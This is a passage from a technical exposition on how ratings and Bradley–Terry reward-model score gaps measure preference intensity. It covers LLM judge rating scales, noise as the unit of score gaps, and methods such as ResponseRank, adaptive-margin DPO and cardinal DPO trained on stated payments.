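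If the same rater judges two answers on the same item, subtracting one equation from the other leaves only the difference in θ. For θ to have meaningful intervals, this difference must be the same for every rater and item, a requirement called *invariance*. This is much like the requirement in conjoint measurement, except that the contributions of answer, item and rater add up to log-odds instead of reproducing a ranking. Invariance fails if the items measure different qualities, if some raters respond more strongly to quality than others, or if a rater is strict on one item and lenient on another.

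Followers of Rasch keep the equation fixed and treat a poor fit as a fault in the items or the raters. They may merge answer options or remove an item. This preserves the intervals but can narrow what the scale measures. If a rubric item on tone doesn't fit with nine items on accuracy, removing it makes the scale a better measure of accuracy, but the scale then omits tone, which is part of what makes an answer good.

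Sachdeva and Boudol tested language models on comments that people had already rated for hate speech. More than 11,000 annotators had answered ten questions about each comment they saw, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions about 5,990 comments. A scale built only from the models' answers put the comments in nearly the same order as the scale built from people's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

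The intervals did not match as well. The questions about respect, insults and attacks had similar spacing on both scales, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. Invariance also failed for 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, where the model's severity on that question differed significantly from its overall severity. Most models were less likely than expected to report dehumanisation, violence or calls for genocide, and all of them were more likely than expected to apply the general label "hate speech".

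For the three most severe questions, the thresholds between answer options were also out of order, so some middle options were never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. The models still agreed well with one another on most questions, including the one about violence, so agreement among judges does not show that a rating scale works. The ordered-category model can't reveal disordered thresholds, because it forces them into the right order.

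Correcting for a judge's biases can change how chatbots rank. Katoch and colleagues combined ratings and pairwise choices from MT-Bench, a chatbot test judged by GPT-4, and adjusted for the order of the answers, their length and the judge's preference for models from its own developer. The corrected ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with a plain Bradley–Terry ranking, so about one pair of chatbots in ten changed order. They caution that their statistical model assumes each chatbot has a single ability, although chatbots may be good at different things.

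### Numbers that language models choose

Language models that give ratings often use only a few of the available numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked five open models to score political texts from 1 to 9. When rating how negative campaign advertisements were, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. The human reference scores, which came from pairwise comparisons, did not cluster this way, and the most common scores differed between models. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case in the marking of Thai law essays. Claude Haiku 4.5 could give half marks, but all 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5, even though it wrote coherent legal explanations for them.

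Bunching makes the differences between ratings hard to interpret. Two advertisements that score 1 and 8 might barely differ, while two that both score 8 might be far apart. One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before it answers. If it assigns 60 per cent to 8 and 40 per cent to 7, the weighted average is 7.6. Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons by language models gave better measurements than direct scores, and that these weighted averages were better still. However, the averages treat the numbers as equally spaced, and they help less when a model is nearly certain of its answer, as the larger Llama model often was.

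*Ordinal probabilistic reward models* use the same probabilities in training without assuming equal spacing. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model assigns a probability to each rating, and training raises the probability that the chosen response has a higher rating than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response has a 60 per cent chance of a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of a 3, and the rejected response is equally likely to be a 3 or a 2. The chosen response is higher with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Renumbering the levels 2, 3 and 4 as 2, 3 and 10 doesn't change this probability, because the loss uses only their order. A developer who averages the levels to get a single score is again assuming equal spacing. The method improved accuracy on reward model benchmarks by 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier models. Additional training with the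 labels "good", "normal" and "bad", which tie the levels to absolute quality, added at most one percentage point to average accuracy on three of the four benchmarks.

If ratings were on an interval scale, the range of numbers a judge uses shouldn't matter. Adding 4 to ratings from −3 to 3 should give the same results as asking for ratings from 1 to 7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* by having ten language models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four ranges. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the models' average ratings differed from those of human annotators by only 0.11 points on average. But changing the range alone shifted the difference by up to 0.93 points. On the range from −3 to 3, models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the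 midpoint between least and most toxic.

Guerra and colleagues checked their five-point scale against 1,500 questions with known answers. Four open language models rated a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, giving the correct answers 3.91 on average and the incorrect ones 2.32. When the judges could also see the benchmark's correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The statistical model that combined the judges' ratings had passed the usual checks that its estimates were stable, but those checks don't test whether the ratings track correctness.

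To fix the scale, they used the ratings from judges who had seen the correct answer and assigned a latent quality of 1.5 to the correct answers and −1.5 to the incorrect ones. These two points set the zero point and the unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water do on a thermometer, but they don't determine whether the steps between them are equal. Thermometers filled with Mach's two fluids can likewise agree at both ends and differ in the middle.

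## Subtracting the scores of two responses to one prompt

Medical answer A scores 1.5 higher than B, so the reward model predicts that about 82 per cent of judges will prefer A. If we add 10 to both scores, they become 12.0 and 10.5, but the gap and the percentage stay the same. Adding a constant is the only change to Bradley–Terry scores on a single prompt that preserves the model's predictions. Subtraction within a prompt is therefore better justified than any other calculation on reward scores, and both the size and the sign of the difference are meaningful.

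| Gap | Judges expected to prefer the higher-scoring response | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

Each extra unit of score gap multiplies the odds that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response by about 2.7, but it raises the share of judges who prefer that response by less each time. Going from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 7. Doubling a gap squares the odds. For example, if answer A scores 1.5 above B and 3.0 above C, its odds of being preferred are about 4.5 to 1 when compared with B and about 20 to 1 when compared with C.

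These figures describe how often judges choose a response. A larger gap does not necessarily mean a larger improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

### Agreement and intensity

Nearly everyone would choose $101 over $100, or $200 over $100. Suppose one person in a hundred picks the smaller sum each time. The odds are then 99 to 1 for both choices, and both score gaps are log 99, or about 4.6. *Agreement* (how often people prefer one option to the other) is the same for both choices, even though *intensity* (how much better the preferred option is) differs by a factor of a hundred in dollars.

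Further comparisons do not necessarily help. Suppose people also choose between $101 and $200, and again one in a hundred picks the smaller sum. If the data contains only the choices between $100 and $101 and between $101 and $200, scores of 0, 4.6 and 9.2 fit it perfectly, and the $1 step gets the same score difference as the $99 step. If we add the choice between $100 and $200, the model predicts odds of 9,801 to 1, but the observed odds are 99 to 1. The odds-product test then shows that no scores fit all three choices, but it does not show which improvement is larger.

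The same thing can happen with responses. Nearly every judge would prefer the poem with the corrected comma over the uncorrected one, and a safe dose over a fatal one.

Low agreement can also hide strong preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. In 11 per cent of MultiPref examples and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 examples, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. If the annotators split evenly, the best-fitting score gap is 0, the same as for two responses that nobody can tell apart.

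### The judges' noise as the unit

The unit of a gap comes from the judges' inconsistency. Suppose a judge attaches a value v to each response, but the difference she perceives between two responses fluctuates around the true difference, and she picks whichever seems better at the time. If these fluctuations, or noise, follow a logistic distribution with scale q, as the Bradley–Terry model requires, then

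P(judge prefers A to B) = σ((v(A) − v(B)) / q).

The gap between the two reward model scores corresponds to the difference in value divided by the noise scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out that multiplying the values and the noise by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. A difference in value of 3 with a noise scale of 2 gives a gap of 1.5, and so does a difference of 6 with a noise scale of 4.

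Every score gap therefore grows when the judges are more careful. If a developer gives the judges more time and the noise in their judgments halves, A's lead over B grows from 1.5 to 3.0 and its lead over C from 3.0 to 6.0, although the answers and the judges' opinions of them have not changed. The ratio of the two gaps is still 2.

Majority votes have a similar effect. Suppose three judges vote independently on each pair. If each has an 82 per cent chance of preferring A to B, A wins the vote about 91 per cent of the time, a gap of 2.34. If each has a 95 per cent chance of preferring A to C, A wins 99.3 per cent of the time, a gap of 5.02. The larger gap is now 2.1 times the smaller one, so voting stretches the scale and slightly distorts it.

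Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models on MultiPref, one on majority labels and one on every annotator's label. On held-out pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average 79 per cent chance of winning, compared with 67 per cent for the model trained on every label. So a score gap of 2.0 need not represent the same difference in value in two reward models if their developers collected or combined judgements differently.

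To separate value from noise, we need something already expressed in units of value. Suppose we knew that a judge sees A as better than B 82 per cent of the time, and better by at least one unit of value 73 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1.5 and 1.0, so requiring A to be better by one more unit lowers the log-odds by 0.5. The noise scale is therefore 1/0.5 = 2 units, and A's advantage is 1.5 × 2 = 3 units.

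Khorasani and colleagues prove a general condition under which this kind of calculation works. Even if each strength label in the training data stood for a known amount of value, none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 would meet the condition, and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 would. Most prompts have just one pair of responses.

### Inferring intensity from errors

If the noise were the same for every pair, differences in value would be proportional to gaps, and a gap twice as large would mean an improvement twice as large. The argument that gaps measure intensity has three premises:

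- Judges pick the worse response less often as the difference in value grows.
- The noise has the same scale for every pair.
- The percentages reflect how much each judge wavers, not a division between judges with different tastes.

There is some evidence that annotators make fewer errors when the preference between two responses is stronger. In HelpSteer3, annotators rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues withheld one annotator's judgement of a pair, kept the pair only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same response, and checked whether the withheld judgement matched theirs. It did in 96.35 per cent of the 3,236 cases where the remaining annotators' average strength was at most 1.5, and in all 3,929 cases where it was higher.

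Agreement reached 100 per cent for preferences of moderate strength, so it couldn't rise any further for strong ones, which is the limit that the money example suggested. Khorasani and colleagues add that the test can't distinguish a larger difference in value from a larger difference relative to the noise.

A defender of the argument can reply that large improvements need harder comparisons. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove in *Time will tell* (2018) that if the noise is constant, we can learn the order of two options by comparing each with a third. Suppose that 50 per cent of people would take $100 rather than a theatre ticket, 51 per cent would take $101 and 80 per cent would take $200. Measured against the ticket, $101 leads $100 by 0.04 and $200 leads it by 1.39, and these gaps are much closer to the value of the extra money.

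However, $101 leads $100 by 0.04 when each is compared with the ticket and by 4.6 when they are compared directly. If the noise were constant, the two figures would match. Comparing two sums of money is easy, so people make few errors even when the sums are close, but comparing money with an evening at the theatre is hard. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) discusses models in which the probability of a choice depends on its difficulty as well as on the difference in value.

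Some pairs of responses are also harder to compare than others, so a smaller improvement can produce a larger score gap. Suppose correcting a date improves an answer by 1 unit of value, with a noise scale of 0.5, while a better structure improves it by 3 units but is harder to judge, with a noise scale of 3. Dividing each improvement by its noise scale gives a gap of 2 for the date and 1 for the structure. About 88 per cent of judges would prefer the answer with the corrected date, and about 73 per cent would prefer the one with the better structure.

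A weaker premise is that the noise is constant within each prompt. The equal steps of 1.5 between the medical answers would then represent equal differences in value, even if judging poems were noisier. Comparing gaps across prompts would need a further assumption. The weaker premise is plausible when the pairs are about equally hard to compare, but pairs within one prompt may not be, since the corrected date and the better structure could both be improvements to the same answer.

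Estimating the noise along with the values is not a general solution either. Economists have tried this when inferring people's attitudes to risk from inconsistent choices, but *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that the known problems of constant-noise models persist when the noise varies between people or between sets of options. We also can't simply check choices against a second method, such as asking people to state a value. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) finds that a single stable preference is compatible with any pattern of results if the noise can differ between choosing and valuing and only has to average zero in each.

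Pairwise choices can't confirm the premise that each judge wavers, because the same split could come from judges who have fixed preferences but disagree with one another.

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses in about 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. They examined samples by hand and concluded that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request influenced more than 75 per cent of the disagreements. For example, when one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift, a judge could prefer the 53-word response to the 356-word one without making an error.

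Differences in taste can still count as noise, as in Sun and colleagues' account of annotators, if opinions are equally spread for every pair of responses. But people probably disagree much more about length than about a wrong dose, so this defence has the same problem as assuming constant noise.

A larger score gap is therefore some evidence of a stronger preference when the pairs being considered are similarly hard to compare and judges are far from unanimous on them. Even then, the strength of preference is an average over the judges, and a few of them may strongly prefer the other response.

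Actual reward models don't always predict annotator agreement well either. Zhang and colleagues report that their models' score gaps were similar whether annotators agreed or were divided, even when they trained the models on all the labels. Skywork, an existing model, gave its favoured response an average 84 per cent chance of winning on pairs where annotators agreed, and 76 per cent on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The percentages in the table of gaps are a reward model's predictions and can be wrong.

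### Training on relative strength

Developers can supplement choices with other signs of preference intensity, such as the graded labels already described. Response time may be another. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a psychological account of decisions, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and it accumulates faster when the options differ more in value. Quick choices should therefore indicate strong preferences, but response time also varies because some annotators are slower and long texts take longer to read.

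*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing times only within groups, for example among judgements by the same annotator on texts of similar length. Suppose an annotator took 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds to judge three pairs. Training then pushes the reward model towards scoring the preferred response higher in every pair, with the largest gap for the quickest choice. It uses only the order of the times, so a choice made in half the time need not get twice the gap. If a group contains a single pair, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

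Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals on MultiPref, training 30 reward models with each.

| Signal of strength | Mean score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry loss) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Response time did no better than a random order. Stated strength did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant amount. The recorded times had a correlation of only −0.05 with agreement. They also included time spent on extra labels and written justifications, which may have obscured the time taken by the decision.

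Response times did help in simulations where they depended on known values. The method matched the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry loss using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. It also recovered the relative sizes of the gaps better. Kaufmann and colleagues measured this by correlating the true and learned gaps, which is a suitable test because the correlation doesn't depend on the unit or the zero point.

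The agreement signal mixed agreement with intensity, so the gain from using it does not show which of the two the score gaps reflect. A clear preference counted as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, and opposing preferences were subtracted. Four slight preferences for a response therefore counted the same as three clear preferences for it and one clear preference against it. The comparison with the ordinary loss was also uneven. Both methods learned the direction of each preference from one randomly chosen annotator, but the agreement signal used all four. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all four labels would have been a fairer baseline.

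Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, instead ask a labeller directly which of two preferences is stronger. This is the ordering of differences that can justify an interval scale without any concatenation of responses. If the labeller considers A's advantage over C greater than its advantage over B, the loss is

−log σ([r(A) − r(C)] − [r(A) − r(B)]),

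where training treats the smaller gap as a fixed margin for the larger one to exceed. With gaps of 3.0 and 1.5 the loss is 0.20. If both gaps were 1.5 it would be 0.69, and training would widen the gap between A and C.

This loss was used in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model and scores a response as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The margins could grow without limit and make training unstable, so they were capped. The size of the learned gaps may therefore depend on the cap as well as on the labels.

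The first experiment derived the labels from scores that language models had given to responses in a public dataset. A larger reward model scored the new policy's responses above those of ordinary DPO 62.4 per cent of the time. Using the score differences directly as margins gave 61.3 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. In the second experiment, which used labels from GPT-4.1-mini on 5,000 preferences, the figures were 62.2 and 56.9 per cent. Neither experiment used human labels of this kind, so we don't yet know how consistently people can give them.

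One variant compared every preference with two weaker ones instead of pairing preferences at random. It ordered responses more accurately than ordinary DPO, picking the better one in 80.0 per cent of test pairs rather than 71.2 per cent, but its gaps matched the score differences less closely, with a correlation of 0.24 rather than 0.29. Its responses won only 57.8 per cent of comparisons with those of ordinary DPO. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the variant learned noisy, weak preferences at the expense of strong ones.

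### Ten reward models on the same data

The gap between two responses' scores also varies between reward models trained on identical judgements. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same conversations, changing only the order of the training examples. For each pair of responses, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, and called the mean of the ten gaps the strength of the preference.

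| Request | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with a running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

For the address, the annotator chose a refusal over a response that gave one, and the reward models also scored the refusal higher. For the running routine, both responses asked what the user wanted. The negative gap for the study advice means that the models gave a higher score to the response the annotator rejected. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean gap.

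A gap of 9.16 corresponds to odds of about 9,500 to 1. A gap one standard deviation smaller gives odds of about 3,500 to 1, and one standard deviation larger gives about 26,000 to 1. Which figure is right can't be determined from a dataset with one judgement per pair. In general, the ten models differed most on pairs with very large positive or negative gaps, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that errors in a gap grow as the probability nears 0 or 1.

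The mean gap is useful for finding doubtful labels. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs, and it agreed with the original annotators on only 16.4 per cent of the 500 pairs with the lowest mean gaps, 54.4 per cent of pairs with gaps near 0, and 95.6 per cent of the 500 with the highest. Reversing the labels of the fifth of training pairs with the lowest mean gaps also improved the accuracy of reward models trained on them.

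These tests measure agreement, though, and GPT-4 might share some of the reward models' biases. Wang and colleagues also trained a new reward model with the mean gaps as margins, so pairs with a larger gap got a larger margin. Since all ten models learned from the same choices, these margins contain no independent information about the intensity of the preferences, and a mistake that all ten share would not increase the spread of their gaps.

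## Comparing and averaging scores across prompts

A developer choosing between two policies usually compares their mean reward scores over many prompts. Suppose policy 1 gives response A to the medical question and response B to the poem request, while policy 2 does the reverse.

| Scores used | Mean of policy 1 | Mean of policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.0 | (0.5 + 5.0) / 2 = 2.75 |
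| 10 added to the medical scores | 8.0 | 7.75 |
| Poem scores doubled | 5.0 | 5.25 |

Policy 1 leads by 1.5 on the medical question and trails by 1.0 on the poem, so its mean is 0.25 higher, half the difference between these gaps. Adding 10 to the medical scores raises both means by 5, because each policy answers the medical question once. The order stays the same because the shift cancels when one policy's score is subtracted from the other's. Doubling the poem scores reverses the order, because Policy 1 then trails by 2.0 on the poem.

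Each prompt can therefore have its own zero point without affecting the comparison, as long as both policies answer the same prompts. Anna and Ben could likewise compare their mean climbs because each had climbed one hill in each valley. But the prompts must share a unit. Doubling the scores on poem requests has the same effect on the comparison as counting every poem request twice, so the choice of units determines how much each prompt counts.

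Meta's method gives a "potential gain" of 1.25 for the running example, and this figure passes the same test. It is the mean of two gaps, 1.5 and 1.0, between the scores of the best and the median response to each prompt, so the scores for the two prompts must share a unit but need not share a zero point.

### When the prompts differ

Suppose a developer tests one policy in March on 50 medical questions and 50 poem requests like those in the running example, and it always gives response A. Its mean score is 3.5. In April the developer tests a second policy on 10 medical questions and 90 poem requests. It always gives the worse response B, yet its mean is 3.65. Subtracting 4 from every poem score is an admissible shift, but it changes the means to 1.5 and 0.05, so which policy looks better depends on the choice of zero points.

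Drawing both sets of prompts at random from the same source reduces the problem, since large samples will contain similar shares of each kind of prompt. Differences between the prompts' zero points then only add noise to the comparison, and using the same prompts in both sets removes that noise.

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, warn that a very good response to one request may score 1 while a mediocre response to another scores 100. They still plot the mean score during training, but they compare the trained model with the original on the same requests, so each request's zero point cancels out.

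They also deny that gaps are comparable across prompts, so a gap of 1,000 on one prompt need not reflect a larger difference than a gap of 1 on another. The Bradley–Terry model does allow this comparison, because equal gaps mean equal odds of preference on every prompt. But their caution is reasonable for large gaps, which reward models estimate poorly.

Large gaps can dominate a mean. If a new policy gains 1,000 on one prompt and loses 1 on each of 999 others, its mean score rises by 0.001, even though about 73 per cent of judges would prefer the old policy's response on each of those 999 prompts. Averaging the predicted share of judges who prefer the new policy's response avoids this, and the new policy would then win only 27 per cent of comparisons. But this average measures how many judges prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it, and a developer might accept slightly worse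 poems on many prompts to remove one response that recommends a fatal dose.

### What rankings leave open

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, work out which features of the scores matter for choosing between models. They assume that a developer's preferences over whole models are complete, transitive and continuous. They also assume *independence*, which means that if the developer prefers one model to another, mixing both with a third model in the same proportion does not change the preference. It follows that there is a reward r such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher total, calculated by averaging r over the model's responses to each prompt and adding up the averages.

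Their uniqueness theorem states that another reward r′ represents the same preferences exactly when

r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

If two reward functions r and r′ put all models in the same order by total score, then r′ = a × r + b(x), with one factor a for all prompts and a separate shift b(x) for each. Whitfill and Slocum prove this from the fact that both totals change in proportion when we mix two models. Since they also order all models the same way, one total must be a straight-line function of the other, with slope a. The remainder, r′ − a × r, then adds the same amount to every model's total. Changing the response to one prompt cannot alter that amount, so the remainder must be the same for all responses to that prompt.

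The assumptions exclude some reasonable preferences. Suppose a developer wants a model to give the same answer to two wordings of a question and doesn't mind which answer it gives. No sum of separate rewards for the two prompts can express this, because the value of each answer depends on the answer to the other prompt.

If training can improve every response, ranking the responses to each prompt is enough to compare policies. A policy that gives response A to both the medical question and the poem request beats policies 1 and 2 whatever the units. A common unit matters when improving some responses makes others worse, either because the network has limited capacity or because the penalty keeps it close to the reference model. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO training run and found that 27 per cent of them had a higher loss than at the start, although the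 average loss fell. This suggests that training involves such trade-offs, though a higher loss doesn't prove that the model's own responses got worse.

Their main theorem is that no algorithm that sees only the order of responses to each prompt can always find the developer's preferred model. The proof needs only two models, such as policies 1 and 2, and two prompts. Suppose one developer values the step from B to A at 1.5 on the medical question and 1.0 on the poem, while another values it at 1.5 and 2.0. The first prefers policy 1 and the second prefers policy 2, but both rank A above B on each prompt. The algorithm therefore receives the same data from both developers and must return the same policy, which is wrong for one of them.

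More comparisons of this kind do not help, because the two developers would agree on all of them. But the theorem doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in practice, and an algorithm could still find the right model for most developers.

### Money as a common unit

Whitfill and Slocum collected the missing information by asking labellers how much they would pay to receive the better of two responses instead of the worse. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements on pairs from two public datasets, and reported that naming a price took them roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing. One of them put a value of 6.34 on replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a real answer about data structures. A slightly more formal explanation of the nuclear family was worth 0.13.

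They then changed DPO into *cardinal DPO* (CDPO), which trains the score gap between two responses to match the stated payment instead of just making the preferred response score higher. For each pair, the loss is the squared difference between the gap and the payment. On held-out pairs, CDPO's squared error in predicting payments was 55.92 per cent lower than ordinary DPO's.

This figure probably overstates how much more CDPO had learned about the strength of preferences. Squared error depends on the unit as well as on how well the gaps track the payments, and only CDPO could fit its unit to them. Suppose a set of predictions has a correlation of 0.3 with the payments and the same variance. Its mean squared error is 1.4 times that variance. Multiplying the predictions by 0.3 lowers this to 0.91 times, a reduction of 35 per cent, without adding any information. Whitfill and Slocum matched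 the spread of the payments to that of Bradley–Terry scores before training, which limits the difference in units but doesn't remove CDPO's advantage.

A more direct experiment compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers chose the better response to each prompt, stated their payments and then said which model they preferred overall. Each training method could adjust only the weight given to each model. CDPO favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90.27 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.29 per cent for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 91.67 per cent and DPO in 33.33 per cent, with ties counting as correct for both.

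This is good evidence that payments contain information about trade-offs that choices leave out. Someone who would pay $5 for the better response to one prompt and $1 for the better response to each of the other two can reasonably prefer the model that wins only on the first. But Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, so the difference may be somewhat too large. The experiment also doesn't show that payments from different people are comparable, only that labellers' payments agree with their own overall preferences.

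Two further experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter language model. In the first, the "true" utility came from an existing reward model that Whitfill and Slocum had trained further on their payment data. CDPO learned from the differences between the reward model's scores, while DPO learned only from the signs of those differences. Measured by the same reward model, CDPO's gain over the starting model was about 50 per cent larger than DPO's, and CDPO had gained more after 2,000 training steps than DPO had after more than 14,000. This shows that CDPO can use exact differences when it has them. Because one reward model provided both the training labels and the evaluation scores, the experiment doesn't test whether people can supply such differences.

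The last experiment used the labellers' payments directly.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

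Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated importance and separated substance from style. The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO does better where more is at stake and worse on style. But Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures, and several are close to chance. The results also depend heavily on the penalty weight β. With β = 0.01, CDPO led 65.0 to 50.0 per cent on the unweighted measure, and with β = 0.25 both methods scored 34.0 per cent.

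### What the payments assume

The labellers said what they would pay but never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite a finding from experimental economics that stated and actual payments usually do not differ greatly. Their uniqueness theorem is a better defence, because it implies that uniform exaggeration does no harm. If people always claim they would pay double the true amount, every gap doubles and the order of models stays the same.

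Uneven exaggeration is more serious. Suppose a labeller would really pay $1.00 for the better medical answer and $1.20 for the better poem, but doubles the medical figure because health sounds important. The true values favour policy 2, but the stated values of $2.00 and $1.20 favour policy 1.

People also differ in how freely they name large sums, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's payments by their standard deviation. They argue that this is harmless because multiplying a reward by a constant leaves the preferences unchanged. That is true for one person, but the training data combined five people's payments, and only one labeller priced each pair. Dividing this way therefore scales groups of prompts by up to five different factors, whereas the theorem allows only one factor for all prompts.

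Suppose one labeller values three medical corrections at $2, $6 and $10, and another values three improvements to poems at $0.20, $0.60 and $1.00. Dividing each labeller's values by their standard deviation makes the two sets identical. This is right if the first labeller just names larger sums, but wrong if medical corrections are worth ten times as much. If each labeller receives a large random sample of prompts, everyone's mix of prompts will be similar, and the division mostly removes differences in how people use money. Having several labellers price the same pairs would help check this.

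The dataset also mixes judgements of value in money with judgements of value relative to a reference improvement, which was set at 1.

Asking for an amount in dollars doesn't guarantee that the answers share a scale. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this using language models' estimates of what a user would pay. Suppose a model estimates that a hotel room priced at $100 is worth $150 to the user and another priced at $120 is worth $180. The second room is then the better deal by $10, so the model's answer should be $10 when asked directly how much that room's price could rise before the user became indifferent between the two. Across six language models and examples about flights, apartments and hotels, the direct answers often differed substantially from the calculated amounts, and averaging repeated answers did not remove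 the discrepancy.

This result concerns language models, but human payments should satisfy similar tests. For example, the amount a labeller would pay to replace medical answer C with B, plus the amount they would pay to replace B with A, should equal the amount they would pay to replace C with A.

### Whether repeated choices would be enough

The impossibility theorem assumes that each comparison reveals only which response is better. If judges sometimes err and the data records how often they choose each response, the two developers in the proof may no longer produce the same data. Suppose each developer's judges share the developer's values and the noise in their choices has a scale of 1 on every prompt. The first developer's judges prefer A on the medical question 82 per cent of the time and on the poem 73 per cent of the time. The second developer's judges prefer A 82 and 88 per cent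 of the time, so an algorithm can tell the developers apart.

If the noise is equal on all prompts, choice frequencies determine the gaps in a common unit, and the uniqueness theorem requires nothing more. If the noise differs between prompts, the impossibility returns. Suppose the second developer's judges are twice as noisy on poems. The step of 2.0 then produces a gap of only 1.0, and these judges, like the first developer's judges, prefer the better poem 73 per cent of the time.

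Whitfill and Slocum object that most pairs receive only one judgement. Pooling similar pairs partly addresses this, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that a Bradley–Terry model can learn a significant amount about distances from choices alone.

Whitfill and Slocum also cite the distribution of payments as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because it has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the model requires a logistic distribution only for the errors in judging a given pair, and does not restrict how the sizes of the gaps vary from one pair to another.

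Knowing that the noise follows some regular rule isn't enough either. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) consider judges who choose each response with probability proportional to its utility, instead of to the exponential of its utility. They prove that an algorithm that knows this can still end up with a model far worse than the best one.

We can see why by treating the worth parameters, e^r, as the utilities. Subtracting 4 from all the poem scores then divides the poems' utilities by about 55 without changing any predicted choice. This reverses the order of the policies' mean worths, from 31.0 for policy 1 and 75.0 for policy 2 to 4.2 and 2.2. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores is a harmless shift if the scores are the utilities, but with worths as the utilities it sets the unit for that prompt.

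### Strategies that never come first

Zhao and colleagues also measure how much a developer can lose by using only rankings. They treat a pretrained language model as a collection of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which question. The model can't treat every question separately, so some questions have to share a strategy. This resembles an election, with questions as voters and strategies as candidates.

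In one of their examples, the model can't distinguish between three questions, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them. The following utilities fit the example.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

C has the highest total but never comes first, and A beats it on two of the three questions. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that RLHF behaves like a *Borda count* in such cases. With three candidates, a Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF would choose A. No other method that uses only rankings can do better in every case. If C's utilities were 0.1 on every question, the rankings would be the same but A would be the best strategy.

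Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on training from comparisons that holds even when the comparisons are unlimited and error-free, provided there are many more questions than the model can tell apart. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some set of utilities for which the best achievable average utility exceeds the algorithm's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

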